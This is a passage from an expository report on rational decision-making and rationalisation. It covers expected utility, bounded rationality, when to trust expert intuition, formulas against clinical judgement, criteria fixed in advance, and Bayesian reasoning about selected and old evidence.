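EU(box A) = 0.4 × £800 − 0.6 × £200 = £200

The inquirer should buy box A, although it is probably empty. Pounds would be a poor substitute for utility if the inquirer needed the £200 for rent. Even if box A turns out to be empty, the decision was right by this standard, which depends on the inquirer's credences when buying. The example also shows why a rational belief doesn't settle what to do, since someone who asked only where the diamond probably was would have bought box B.

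### Why not calculate every time

The formula can show when looking for more evidence costs too much. If the inquirer could find out for certain which box held the diamond, the expected gain would be 0.6 × £500 + 0.4 × £800 = £620. That is £420 more than the £200 expected from buying box A now, so certainty is worth £420. An inquirer who would lose £450 in wages by examining the boxes properly should buy box A now.

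Calculating also takes time. A shopper who spends ten minutes estimating the expected utilities of two brands of soap probably loses more in time than they gain by choosing the better soap. A fire commander who stopped at the door to assign probabilities might be too late to save the house. Someone who calculated expected utility before every decision would therefore often do worse, by that same standard, than someone who relied on habits and rules of thumb.

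If people use calculation to decide whether calculating is worthwhile, they face a regress. They have to estimate the expected utility of calculating, but this estimate takes time too, so they would first have to work out whether to make it. The regress ends only when someone does something without having calculated whether to do it. This is not a serious problem, because people can assess a habit or rule in advance, when they have time, by how well it has worked in similar cases.

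Some problems are also too big to solve by checking every possibility. A salesman who must visit 20 towns, starting and finishing at one of them, has about 60 million billion possible routes. A computer checking a billion routes a second would take nearly two years, and adding five more towns would raise that to almost ten million years. Cleverer methods can find the shortest route among many more towns, but a good route found in a minute is usually enough for the salesman.

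Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for the rationality of people with limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation. He argued that such people need efficient ways of finding good solutions, and that prescribing the best solution is pointless if nobody can find it with acceptable effort. One efficient way is satisficing, which means setting a level that would be good enough and stopping at the first option that reaches it. Chess players do this, and Simon reports that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches of the enormous tree of possible moves before choosing one.

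### Must people go through their reasons first?

Experts often choose without going through any explicit reasons at all. There is a simple argument that such decisions are irrational, however well they turn out:

1. A rational decision rests on adequate reasons.
2. A decision rests on reasons only if the person went through those reasons before deciding.
3. People who decide by intuition have not gone through their reasons.
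4. So intuitive decisions are not rational.

The third premise is true by the definition of intuition. The first is reasonable if "adequate" means adequate as far as the person can tell. *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* gives the example of lemonade that contains arsenic, which is a conclusive reason not to drink it. Someone who sees no sign of the poison isn't irrational to drink it, while someone who drinks harmless lemonade that appears to be poisoned may well be irrational. On this account, rationality depends on how a person responds to apparent reasons. The way the glass looks can provide such a reason before the person has formed any belief about what is in it.

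The second premise is the weak one. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess grandmasters generally spotted the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Suppose a master looks at a position and immediately sees a strong attack on a badly defended king. The weak defence is a good reason for the attack, and it also brought the attack to mind. If one more pawn had protected the king, the master would have thought of a different move. The decision is therefore based on that reason according to both the causal and the dispositional accounts of basing, although the master never deliberated about it.

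A defender of the premise could reply that masters check their moves before playing them. They usually do, and so do fire commanders. In 1986 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders decide under time pressure, expecting them to compare two options. Usually a commander thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and adopted it if it seemed likely to work. If it had a flaw, the commander modified it or went on to the next most plausible option. But a commander who checks in this way is testing whether the plan will work, not reviewing the cues that brought it to mind, and those cues are a large part of the reason for choosing it.

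The premise would also rule out conscious reasoning. Someone who reasons consciously has to see that each step follows from the one before, and normally makes that judgement without further reasoning. If every such judgement needed its own consciously reviewed reasons, nobody could finish an argument.

The second premise is partly right, because having good reasons available isn't enough. In an example from Rosa's *In order to be rational you need to know how to reason* (2016), Amanda knows a fact that logically implies a complicated claim, but she can't follow the logic, so she would be guessing if she believed the claim. Rosa concludes that a belief is rational for a person only if that person knows how to reason to it, which involves a systematic disposition to draw inferences of that type. Rosa is writing about inference, but something similar applies to intuition. A chess beginner sees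 the same pieces as the master but could find the winning attack only by a lucky guess, whereas the master reliably finds strong moves in a great many positions.

### When to trust an intuition

It is difficult to tell from the inside whether one has the master's ability or is guessing. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying experts who get them right. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expected to disagree, and found that they largely agreed about when to trust an intuition. They adopted Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, and the cue retrieves an answer from memory. Skilled intuition therefore has two conditions:

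- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, signs that really do go with what the person is trying to judge.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with good feedback.

The environment need not be perfectly predictable. Poker players can't know the next card, but some bets are reliably better than others, and players can learn to recognise them. By contrast, a share trader has little to learn from, however long their career, because if public information could predict how well a particular share would do, the price would already reflect it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term political forecasts for many years and found they were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

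In some environments, frequent and consistently favourable feedback is misleading. In the early twentieth century, a physician often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each intuition by feeling the patient's tongue, and the patients he picked out did fall ill. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was causing the disease he thought he was predicting.

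Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is reliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and later called this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the safe way to judge an intuition, including one's own, is to ask how regular the environment is and how the person learned its regularities.

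Those questions apply to a particular task, since people in one profession can have skilled intuitions about some tasks and not others. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable, the money customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on experts in 1992 and found good performance by livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, among others, and poor performance by stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and people who select staff.

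### Explaining an intuition afterwards

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. The researchers took them through particular cases they remembered and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

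The nurses were finding reasons for judgements they had already made, but nothing suggests that they were rationalising. No distorting factor had made them favour the conclusion that a baby was ill, and they were trying to work out what they had noticed. They could also admit that they didn't know, which people who need an excuse rarely do.

An honest attempt to explain a decision can still give the wrong reason. A nurse might cite a baby's colour because every textbook does, even though it was the baby's breathing that alarmed her. This is confabulation, and the shoppers who praised the sheerness of the stockings may have made the same kind of mistake. Confabulation becomes rationalisation if something other than evidence steers the search for reasons. Suppose a fire commander orders the crew out of a house on a hunch, the house burns down, and the owner complains. If the commander then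 reports that the floor felt hot, we can't tell from the statement alone whether the memory is accurate or whether a wish to avoid blame turned a faint impression into a decisive one.

Researchers can ask whether the commander would treat a hot floor as a reason to leave in other houses, including one where staying would have made the commander look better. They can also test whether the cue is valid. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the infection cues with nurses at a different hospital and used them to train new staff. This is strong evidence that the cues indicate infection, but weaker evidence that any particular nurse relied on them in a particular case.

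### Formulas against experts

Where the conditions for skilled intuition are not met, a simple explicit procedure often does better than an expert. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included violence, relapse and success in education. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

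In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found that formulas built to imitate clinicians' judgements were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 patients whose diagnoses others had made independently. For each clinician, he worked out the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, and he tested the resulting formula on new cases.

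A formula that copies a clinician can be more accurate than the clinician because it is consistent, whereas people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Suppose a clinician's formula correlates with the truth at 0.5, and the clinician's judgements correlate with the formula at 0.8. If the clinician departs from the formula at random, the judgements will correlate with the truth at only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A clinician who departed from it for good reasons could do better than the formula, but in Goldberg's task the departures were evidently mostly random. A large review by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth in 2008 strongly supported both the effect and the explanation.

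Simon describes a simpler case of the same weakness. Experimenters show people a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and the rest are 0, and reward them for predicting the next one. Someone who always guessed X would be right 70% of the time, but people almost never do this. They look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time and 0 about 30%, so they are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

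These results are good grounds for using formulas in recurring decisions whose outcomes can be recorded. They don't show that experience is worthless, since an experienced clinician may do better than a novice but worse than a formula. They also don't help much with a decision nobody has faced before, because there are no past outcomes from which to work out the weights.

### When giving reasons makes choices worse

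The best-known evidence against explicit reasoning is a study of strawberry jam in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). Forty-nine students each tasted five jams and then rated them. Before rating, some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. The ratings of the students who analysed their reasons correlated with experts' rankings at 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the others. In another study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons or evaluated every feature of every course also agreed less with expert opinion.

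Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can focus people on poor criteria, which they then use. A student may never have cared how chunky a jam was, but chunkiness is easy to describe, so it goes on the list and affects the rating. This resembles the case of the home-hunter whose estate agent mentioned a noisy road, except that the students influenced themselves.

In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out weaknesses in the jam experiment. Most students gave their reasons after tasting all five jams, so they may have muddled the flavours. In an early version, five students gave reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to show much. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they had written, perhaps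 because they thought the experimenters would check for consistency.

A student who prefers a jam the experts dislike hasn't obviously made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) partly answered this objection when they found that people were less satisfied with their own choices after analysing their reasons. The jam result also comes from a small sample, and nobody seems to have published a large direct replication.

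The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that people choose best among complicated options when they are distracted and leave the decision to unconscious thought, but this bolder claim has held up poorly. In an early study, 60% of distracted participants picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who had thought carefully. Another Dutch team later ran an experiment with almost 400 people, varying the distraction, the time allowed and the complexity of the choice. About 60% chose the best option regardless of how they made the decision.

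The case against explicit reasoning is therefore weaker than its reputation, but Wilson and Schooler's explanation is plausible where people already have a good feel for something they can't easily describe. Most people have eaten a lot of jam and had immediate feedback on it, whereas someone predicting which of two strangers will be the better accountant in three years has had no comparable experience or feedback.

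### Criteria fixed in advance

In 1772 the scientist Joseph Priestley was deciding whether to become Lord Shelburne's librarian, and Benjamin Franklin wrote to suggest a method. He told Priestley to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, add reasons to each over three or four days, and then see where the balance lay. The method makes it harder to forget a consideration. It offers less protection to people who already favour one option, since they decide what goes in each column and how much it counts.

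Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported this problem in hiring decisions in 2005. People who evaluated applicants for stereotypically male jobs, such as police chief, rated the same qualifications as more important when the male applicant had them. Evaluators who had committed to criteria beforehand did not do this. In an earlier admissions experiment, Gordon Hodson found that criteria shifted in a similar way with the applicant's race.

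The main finding did not replicate. Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues repeated the hiring study with a larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). Men slightly favoured the female applicant (d = 0.13), and women showed almost no preference (d = 0.02). Overall, the applicant's sex did not affect which criteria evaluators endorsed. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected men to discriminate against women. The team suggests that some men guessed the study's purpose and didn't want to seem sexist. People who thought themselves highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women, the opposite of the original finding. This weakens one of the objections to Cushman, because Tierney and Uhlmann had cited the 2005 hiring study as evidence that rationalising is associated with discrimination.

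The repeat did not include the experiment on committing to criteria, so the best evidence for that remedy now comes from a different task. In 2019 Charles Ebersole asked people to judge studies that used different methods to compare home care with day care for children. Participants who had not committed to a standard criticised the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, but those who had said in advance which method they thought more valid did not. What participants wanted to be true had no detectable effect. The experiment therefore supports fixing criteria early to keep expectations from changing them, but it does not show how well this works when people want a particular conclusion to be true.

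An example shows how much freedom the decision-maker has. A manager scores two job applicants, Elena and Tom, out of 10 on a work sample, experience and an interview.

| | Elena | Tom | Weight fixed before | Weight chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 8 | 5 | 50% | 30% |
| Experience | 5 | 7 | 30% | 30% |
| Interview | 6 | 9 | 20% | 40% |
| Total with weights fixed before | 6.7 | 6.4 | | |
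| Total with weights chosen after | 6.3 | 7.2 | | |

In the first version, the manager settles the weights before seeing any applications. Elena's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.7, and Tom's is 6.4, so Elena gets the job.

In the second version, the manager meets both applicants first and takes to Tom, who supports the same football club. She then thinks the job over, decides that it depends heavily on getting on with people, and gives the interview a weight of 40%. Tom now wins by 7.2 to 6.3, although no score has changed. Both sets of weights are defensible. A colleague who saw only the second score sheet would find nothing wrong with it, and the manager might sincerely say that Tom got the job because of the interview. The interview did decide the result, but she gave it that much weight because she liked Tom.

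A smaller change would have been enough for Tom to win. With experience at 30%, Elena wins only while the work sample counts for more than 45%. If the manager had moved seven percentage points from the work sample to the interview, Tom would have won by 6.68 to 6.56, and the change would have felt like a small refinement.

Fixing the weights still leaves room for bias. The manager could give Tom a 9 for an interview that deserved a 7, so it helps to have someone else mark the work samples with the names removed. If she knew beforehand that Tom would apply, she could also choose weights that suit him. Even unbiased weights may be poor. Formulas beat experts in Meehl's studies because they drew on past outcomes, whereas she may have picked 50% because it was a round number.

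She might also learn something relevant from the applicants. Suppose Tom mentions that most of the firm's new customers speak Spanish, and she realises that the job needs a Spanish speaker. It would be odd to ignore this because it wasn't on the list. She can reduce the risk of deceiving herself by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the scores how much Spanish should count, and then testing both applicants' Spanish. If the colleague gives it a large weight and Elena is the one who speaks it, the manager will have to accept that result too.

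## Bayesian reasoning and selected evidence

The manager who scored Elena and Tom had to choose her own weights. On a question of fact, such as which box holds the diamond, probability theory gives a rule for how much each piece of evidence should count. A reader who knows how somebody selected the evidence can use the same rule to correct for the selection.

### Bayes' rule

Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. First, people's credences should obey the laws of probability, so someone with a credence of 0.6 that the diamond is in box B should have a credence of 0.4 that it is in box A. Second, when people learn something,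 they should reduce their credence in the possibilities it rules out to 0 and scale up their other credences in proportion so that they sum to 1.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation, which is simplest with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, where the vertical bar again means "given":

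P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The left side is the odds of the hypothesis after learning E, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of E if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The probability of the hypothesis is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

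Suppose the two boxes carry ten signs between them, and each sign independently has a 0.6 probability of pointing to the right box. An inquirer who starts with no preference has odds of 1 on B. A sign that points to B has a probability of 0.6 if the diamond is there and 0.4 if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. One such sign takes the inquirer from 50% to 60%. If the inquirer examines all ten and finds seven for B and three for A, the three for A cancel three of those for B, leaving four for B. The odds are then 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, which is a credence of 84%.

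A reason can fit a conclusion perfectly and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. A jealous man may be right that an affair would explain why his partner came home late. But if the trains are so bad that she would be just as likely to be late without an affair, her lateness should not change his credence that she is having one.

### Why nobody can plan to become more confident

Before checking a piece of evidence, a person can work out what credence they would have after each possible result. The average of these credences, weighted by how probable each result is, must equal the credence they have now:

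P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The first product on the right is the probability that H and E are both true, and the second is the probability that H is true and E is false. Since E must be either true or false, the two add up to the probability of H.

Yudkowsky (2007) calls this old result *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an analyst who gives 50% credence to a process succeeding exactly half the time and 50% to its success rate being unknown, with every rate equally probable. After five successes in a row, the analyst's credence in the unknown rate has risen to 84%. The sixth trial has an 80% chance of success, which would raise that credence by about 6 points, to 90%, and a 20% chance of failure, which would lower it by about 24 points, to 60%. The rise is four times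 as likely as the fall but a quarter of the size, so the expected change is zero.

So a person can't devise an honest test that they should expect, on average, to make them surer of what they already think. If they are nearly certain of a favourable result, that result can raise their confidence very little, and an unfavourable one would have to lower it a great deal.

The expectation is the inquirer's, and somebody better informed may have a different one. An inquirer who checks one sign on the boxes will end up either 60% or 40% confident that the diamond is in B. The average result is 52% if the diamond is in B and 48% if it is in A. A friend who had peeked could therefore predict which way the inquirer's confidence would tend to move, but the inquirer couldn't.

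The result also assumes that the person will respond to the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, so a predictable shift in confidence is a warning sign. If Dana could have predicted, before thinking about the extra $20, that thinking would on average make her more confident that she could keep it, she was expecting something other than the merits of the case to sway her.

### What the arguer's three signs are worth

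Now suppose the hired arguer for box B examines all ten signs and, whenever at least three of them favour B, shows the reader three that do. The reader sees the stamp, the shine and the weight, all of them genuine.

A naive reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times and gets 3.375, which is a probability of 3.375 ÷ 4.375, or about 77%.

A more careful reader asks how probable it was that the arguer would have three favourable signs to show. The arguer fails only if none, one or two of the ten signs point to B. If the diamond is in B, those chances are:

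- none: 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001
- exactly one: 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.0016
- exactly two: 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0106

Suppose a diamond is in box A or box B, and an arguer for B searches ten independent signs for three that point to B. If the diamond is in B, each sign points to B with a probability of 0.6. The chances that none, one or two of the signs point to B are then about 0.0001, 0.0016 and 0.0106, which add up to about 0.012, so the arguer finds three with a probability of 0.988. If the diamond is in A, each sign points to B with a probability of only 0.4. The same three chances are then about 0.006, 0.040 and 0.121, which add up to 0.167, so the arguer still finds three with a probability of 0.833.

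The likelihood ratio is 0.988 ÷ 0.833, or about 1.19, which raises the careful reader's probability from 50% to 1.19 ÷ 2.19, or about 54%. The arguer's presentation has therefore moved the careful reader's estimate by 4 percentage points and the naive reader's by 27. Which three signs the arguer chose doesn't matter, because all ten are equally reliable.

Evidence that someone would have produced whether or not the conclusion was true is hardly evidence for it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky explains that the naive reader's mistake is to update only on the fact a speaker mentions and ignore how the speaker chose it.

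The answer is 54% rather than 50% because it is slightly harder to make a case for the wrong box. The essay *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) makes this point against readers of Yudkowsky who conclude that a hired arguer's case is no evidence at all. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the case was to make. An arguer who had to show eight favourable signs would rarely manage it for the wrong box.

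An arguer's failure can be much more informative than success. If the arguer couldn't find even three signs for B, the careful reader's credence should fall to about 7%. This reader has a 91% chance of rising to 54% and a 9% chance of falling to 7%, which average 50%, as the theorem requires. The naive reader's credence would average 70% even if it dropped to zero whenever the arguer failed to find three signs. This breaks the rule, because the naive reader could expect, before the arguer spoke, to become more convinced of B.

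If people who badly want to refute a theory can produce only weak objections, that supports the theory. Yudkowsky makes this point when he remarks that nobody can really trust natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. He also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as selected. People who dislike an argument have usually followed the dispute already and know the best evidence for their own side. The argument then gives them no reason to think their side has more evidence they haven't seen, so they should count the new point in full.

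Courts rely on opposed arguers to bring out all the evidence between them. In the box example, this works if each arguer shows every favourable sign, because the reader then sees all ten, but not if each may show only three. If both show three, the reader learns only that between three and seven signs point to B. This is equally probable whichever box holds the diamond, so the reader's probability returns to 50%.

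### Selecting evidence for oneself

People can select one-sided evidence for themselves, as an arguer would, without noticing. Someone who has half decided to leave a job asks why they should go, and three good reasons come to mind. But nearly every job has three faults, so three reasons would have come to mind even if this were the best job they could get. Finding them so easily is therefore weak evidence that leaving is right. Thinking of three reasons to stay as well would not help much, for the same reason that hearing from two arguers limited to three signs each does not. It would be better to compare everything the person can find out about this job with the same information about the likely alternatives.

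Suppose someone hopes the diamond is in B, examines the signs one at a time, and stops as soon as those for B outnumber those for A. If the diamond is in A, B will still pull ahead at some point within ten signs about 59% of the time, whereas someone who always examined all ten would find B ahead only about 17% of the time.

When the person stops, B is exactly one sign ahead, and a Bayesian's credence in B should be 60%, whatever the reason for stopping. (Frequentist statisticians don't accept that the reason can be ignored.) A person who stops there and stays at 60% has the probability right, though they have given up the chance to learn more. They go wrong if they treat the question as settled, or remember only that they looked into it and the evidence favoured B.

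People also count the same reason more than once. If three friends each mention the stamp on box B, but all heard about it from the same auctioneer, the reader has only one sign and should be 60% confident instead of 77%. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found in experiments that many people overlook this, so their beliefs swing too far when they hear a story repeated.

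A reader can make this mistake alone. Suppose a reader has correctly reached 77% credence in B from three independent signs, and then learns of one sign for A. The odds on B should fall from 3.375 to 2.25, which is a credence of 69%. But if the reader responds by reviewing the three old signs and counting them again, the odds become 3.375 × 3.375 ÷ 1.5, or about 7.6, which is a credence of 88%. The reader has become more confident after seeing contrary evidence, and may feel that the belief has survived a test.

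Looking for reasons after an intuition can lead someone to count the same evidence twice. A nurse who feels that a baby is ill and then notices its colour may treat the feeling and the colour as two pieces of evidence. If the colour caused the feeling, noticing it shouldn't make her much surer that the baby is ill.

### When the selection rule is unknown

The careful reader could reach 54% only by knowing what the arguer would do in each case. Other rules could have put the same three signs in front of the reader, with very different results:

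| How the arguer chose | Probability of this result if the diamond is in B | Probability if it is in A | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked three signs before examining any; all three favour B | 0.216 | 0.064 | 77% |
| Shows three favourable signs if there are at least three | 0.988 | 0.833 | 54% |
| Shows every favourable sign; there are exactly three | 0.042 | 0.215 | 16% |

The last case is bad for B because the seven signs that the arguer kept back must all favour A.

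Yudkowsky uses the Monty Hall problem to make the same point. A contestant chooses door 1 of three, one of which has $100,000 behind it, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. The contestant's best choice now depends on the rule the host follows, even though the contestant sees the same thing under each rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't choose, the contestant should switch to door 3, which is now twice as likely as door 1 to have the money. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already chosen the right one, the contestant should keep door 1.

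Researchers call the failure to allow for selection "selection neglect", and Little (2024) proposes that it underlies various political misperceptions. Experiments show that it is common even when people know how the evidence was selected. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. They knew that the computer would then show them at least three numbers, including all the remaining ones on the side they had guessed but not all those on the other side.

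For example, someone who first saw 130 and guessed "above" might then see 110, 130 and 150. The four numbers they have seen average 130. But the two missing numbers must both be below 100, and would be 70 on average, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. Many participants averaged only the numbers on the screen. A short reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of the missing numbers at all.

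A reminder helps less when people don't know the rule. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports an experiment in which each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. The computer drew five balls in each of ten rounds. It showed the student every red ball but only about one in ten of the blue ones, and after each round the student guessed how many balls in the urn were red.

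Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60 in 31% of cases, close to the correct rate of one in three. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden did so in 53% of cases, and those who knew nothing about hidden draws in 57%. Each group had only 62 students, but the difference between knowing the rule and not knowing it is large. All three groups were about equally confident, and they grew more confident over the rounds. Students in the two groups that didn't know the rule often saw samples that were almost entirely red, although they knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

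Someone who rationalises is in much the same position as the students who knew only that some draws were hidden. Dana might accept that her wish for the money influenced which considerations occurred to her. But unless she knows which considerations it kept from her, and how often it would have done so, she can't work out the likelihood ratio she needs to correct for its influence.

She could still estimate the probability that she selected her evidence. Suppose a reader of the three signs thinks it equally likely that they are a random sample and that somebody picked them to favour B. Three randomly sampled signs would all favour B only 14% of the time, whereas an arguer could produce such a list 91% of the time. The one-sided list should therefore raise the reader's credence in selection from 50% to 87%, and it gives a credence in B of 57%. But these figures depend on the reader's initial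 guess about selection, and the bias blind spot makes people bad at judging how far they have selected evidence themselves.

Replacing an unknown rule for selecting evidence is usually easier than estimating it. The reader can ask to see signs 2, 5 and 9, or all ten. A person who distrusts their own memory can work through a checklist someone else wrote, or read the first five reviews of a book by date instead of the five they happen to remember.

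### Inputs chosen to fit the answer

A person can apply Bayes' rule without making any arithmetic mistakes and still be rationalising, because the rule applies to whatever numbers they put into it.

Someone rationalising a conclusion can choose the starting credence, or prior, after seeing the evidence. Suppose they want to end at a credence of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, but the evidence is four times as probable if the conclusion is false. They can claim to have started at odds of 36 to 1, a credence of 97%. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they cannot call this one incoherent. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This rules out some abuses, but people can disagree about which possibilities to spread it over.

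A prior written down after seeing the evidence isn't necessarily bad. If it comes from a published figure, such as the share of new restaurants that close within a year, it would have been the same whatever the evidence was. When no such figure exists, people can state only the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors. Ann and Bob could agree on how probable a study's result was under each hypothesis, even though their different priors would lead them to different conclusions.

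Likelihoods chosen afterwards do more damage, because they can turn any observation into support. Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. An evil life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, since witches were thought to try to seem virtuous. Fear and calm in prison were both treated as signs of guilt.

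It may sound possible to infer guilt from a good life, or from an evil one, but if every life is one or the other, both inferences can't be right. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the accused is a witch, and that half of all accused women have led good lives. If a good life raises the probability to 40%, an evil life must lower it to 20%, because the two must average 30%. A judge could consistently treat both great virtue and great wickedness as suspicious, but only by treating an ordinary life as evidence of innocence. Anyone at the trial of a single woman would have heard only one of the inferences and could have missed the contradiction, so it helps to write down what each possible result would mean before finding out which has occurred.

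A third way to reach a preferred conclusion by Bayesian reasoning is to leave out a hypothesis. Suppose a juror considers only two theories, that the defendant committed the murder and that a burglar did. The defendant's fingerprints on the kitchen knife are perhaps fifty times as probable on the first theory, and the juror becomes almost certain of his guilt. But the defendant often cooked at the victim's house, so his fingerprints would probably be on the knife even if the victim's brother had used it in the murder. A juror who dislikes the defendant may never think of the brother, even while weighing the other two theories fairly.

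One Bayesian response is that credences hold only relative to the hypotheses a person has considered. Someone with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 in two theories may think of a third that seems as probable as the other two together. The three credences become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The first two have halved and kept their ratio of one to two, although nothing new has happened in the world.

### Evidence that everybody already knew

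Bayes' rule describes how people should change their beliefs when they learn something, but people often argue from facts they have known for years. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't explain how such facts support anything. His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts over time in a way that Newton's theory couldn't account for. Astronomers had known about this shift for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it, and physicists counted it strongly in the theory's favour.

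Glymour's argument, which Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), quotes at length, runs as follows:

1. Someone who already knows the evidence E has a credence of 1 in it.
2. They must then have a credence of 1 in E on the assumption that the theory T is true, and likewise on the assumption that it is false.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and E leaves their credence in T unchanged.
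4. So evidence that people already know can't support a new theory.

Much reasoning after the fact consists in noticing that a fact we already know supports a conclusion. If Glymour is right, Bayesians can't distinguish good reasons of this kind from bad ones.

Colin Howson replied that Bayesians should ask how far E would raise a person's credence in T if they didn't already know E. This seems to be how a fair juror treats a fact that came out on the first day of the trial. But Sprenger, in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), describes how hard it is to say what the person would believe without knowing E. Many other things they know may depend on E, and perhaps nobody would have thought of T without it.

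Garber thought that Howson's kind of answer might explain why Mercury's orbit still supports general relativity, but not why Einstein became more confident in 1915. Garber's answer was that Einstein learned then that his theory implied the orbit. The standard Bayesian framework cannot represent this discovery because it assumes that people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garber relaxed this assumption and showed that such a discovery can raise a person's credence in a theory.

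Learning that a theory explains evidence we already have can raise the theory's probability, but that doesn't show when it should. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey added conditions under which it must, though Sprenger points out that they sometimes work only for theories whose probability started below 50%. John Earman raised another difficulty with the case of a physics student who hears that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit before she hears anything else about the theory. She rightly lowers her credence in Newton's theory, but she never knew of Einstein's theory while doubting that it explained the orbit.

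Sprenger's own solution combines Howson's idea with Garber's. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that Einstein did know about the orbit when he became more confident, so it doesn't help to show what would have happened if he hadn't. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, proposes a more radical change, in which the probability of E given T measures how strongly T supports E. That doesn't depend on whether anyone knows E, so the likelihood ratio need not be 1 even when everyone does.

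Climenhaga's reply seems to me the most natural for the cases in this report. The fingerprints support the defendant's guilt to the same degree whether Marta heard about them before or after making up her mind. But someone still has to explain what determines these degrees of support, and Climenhaga leaves several answers open.

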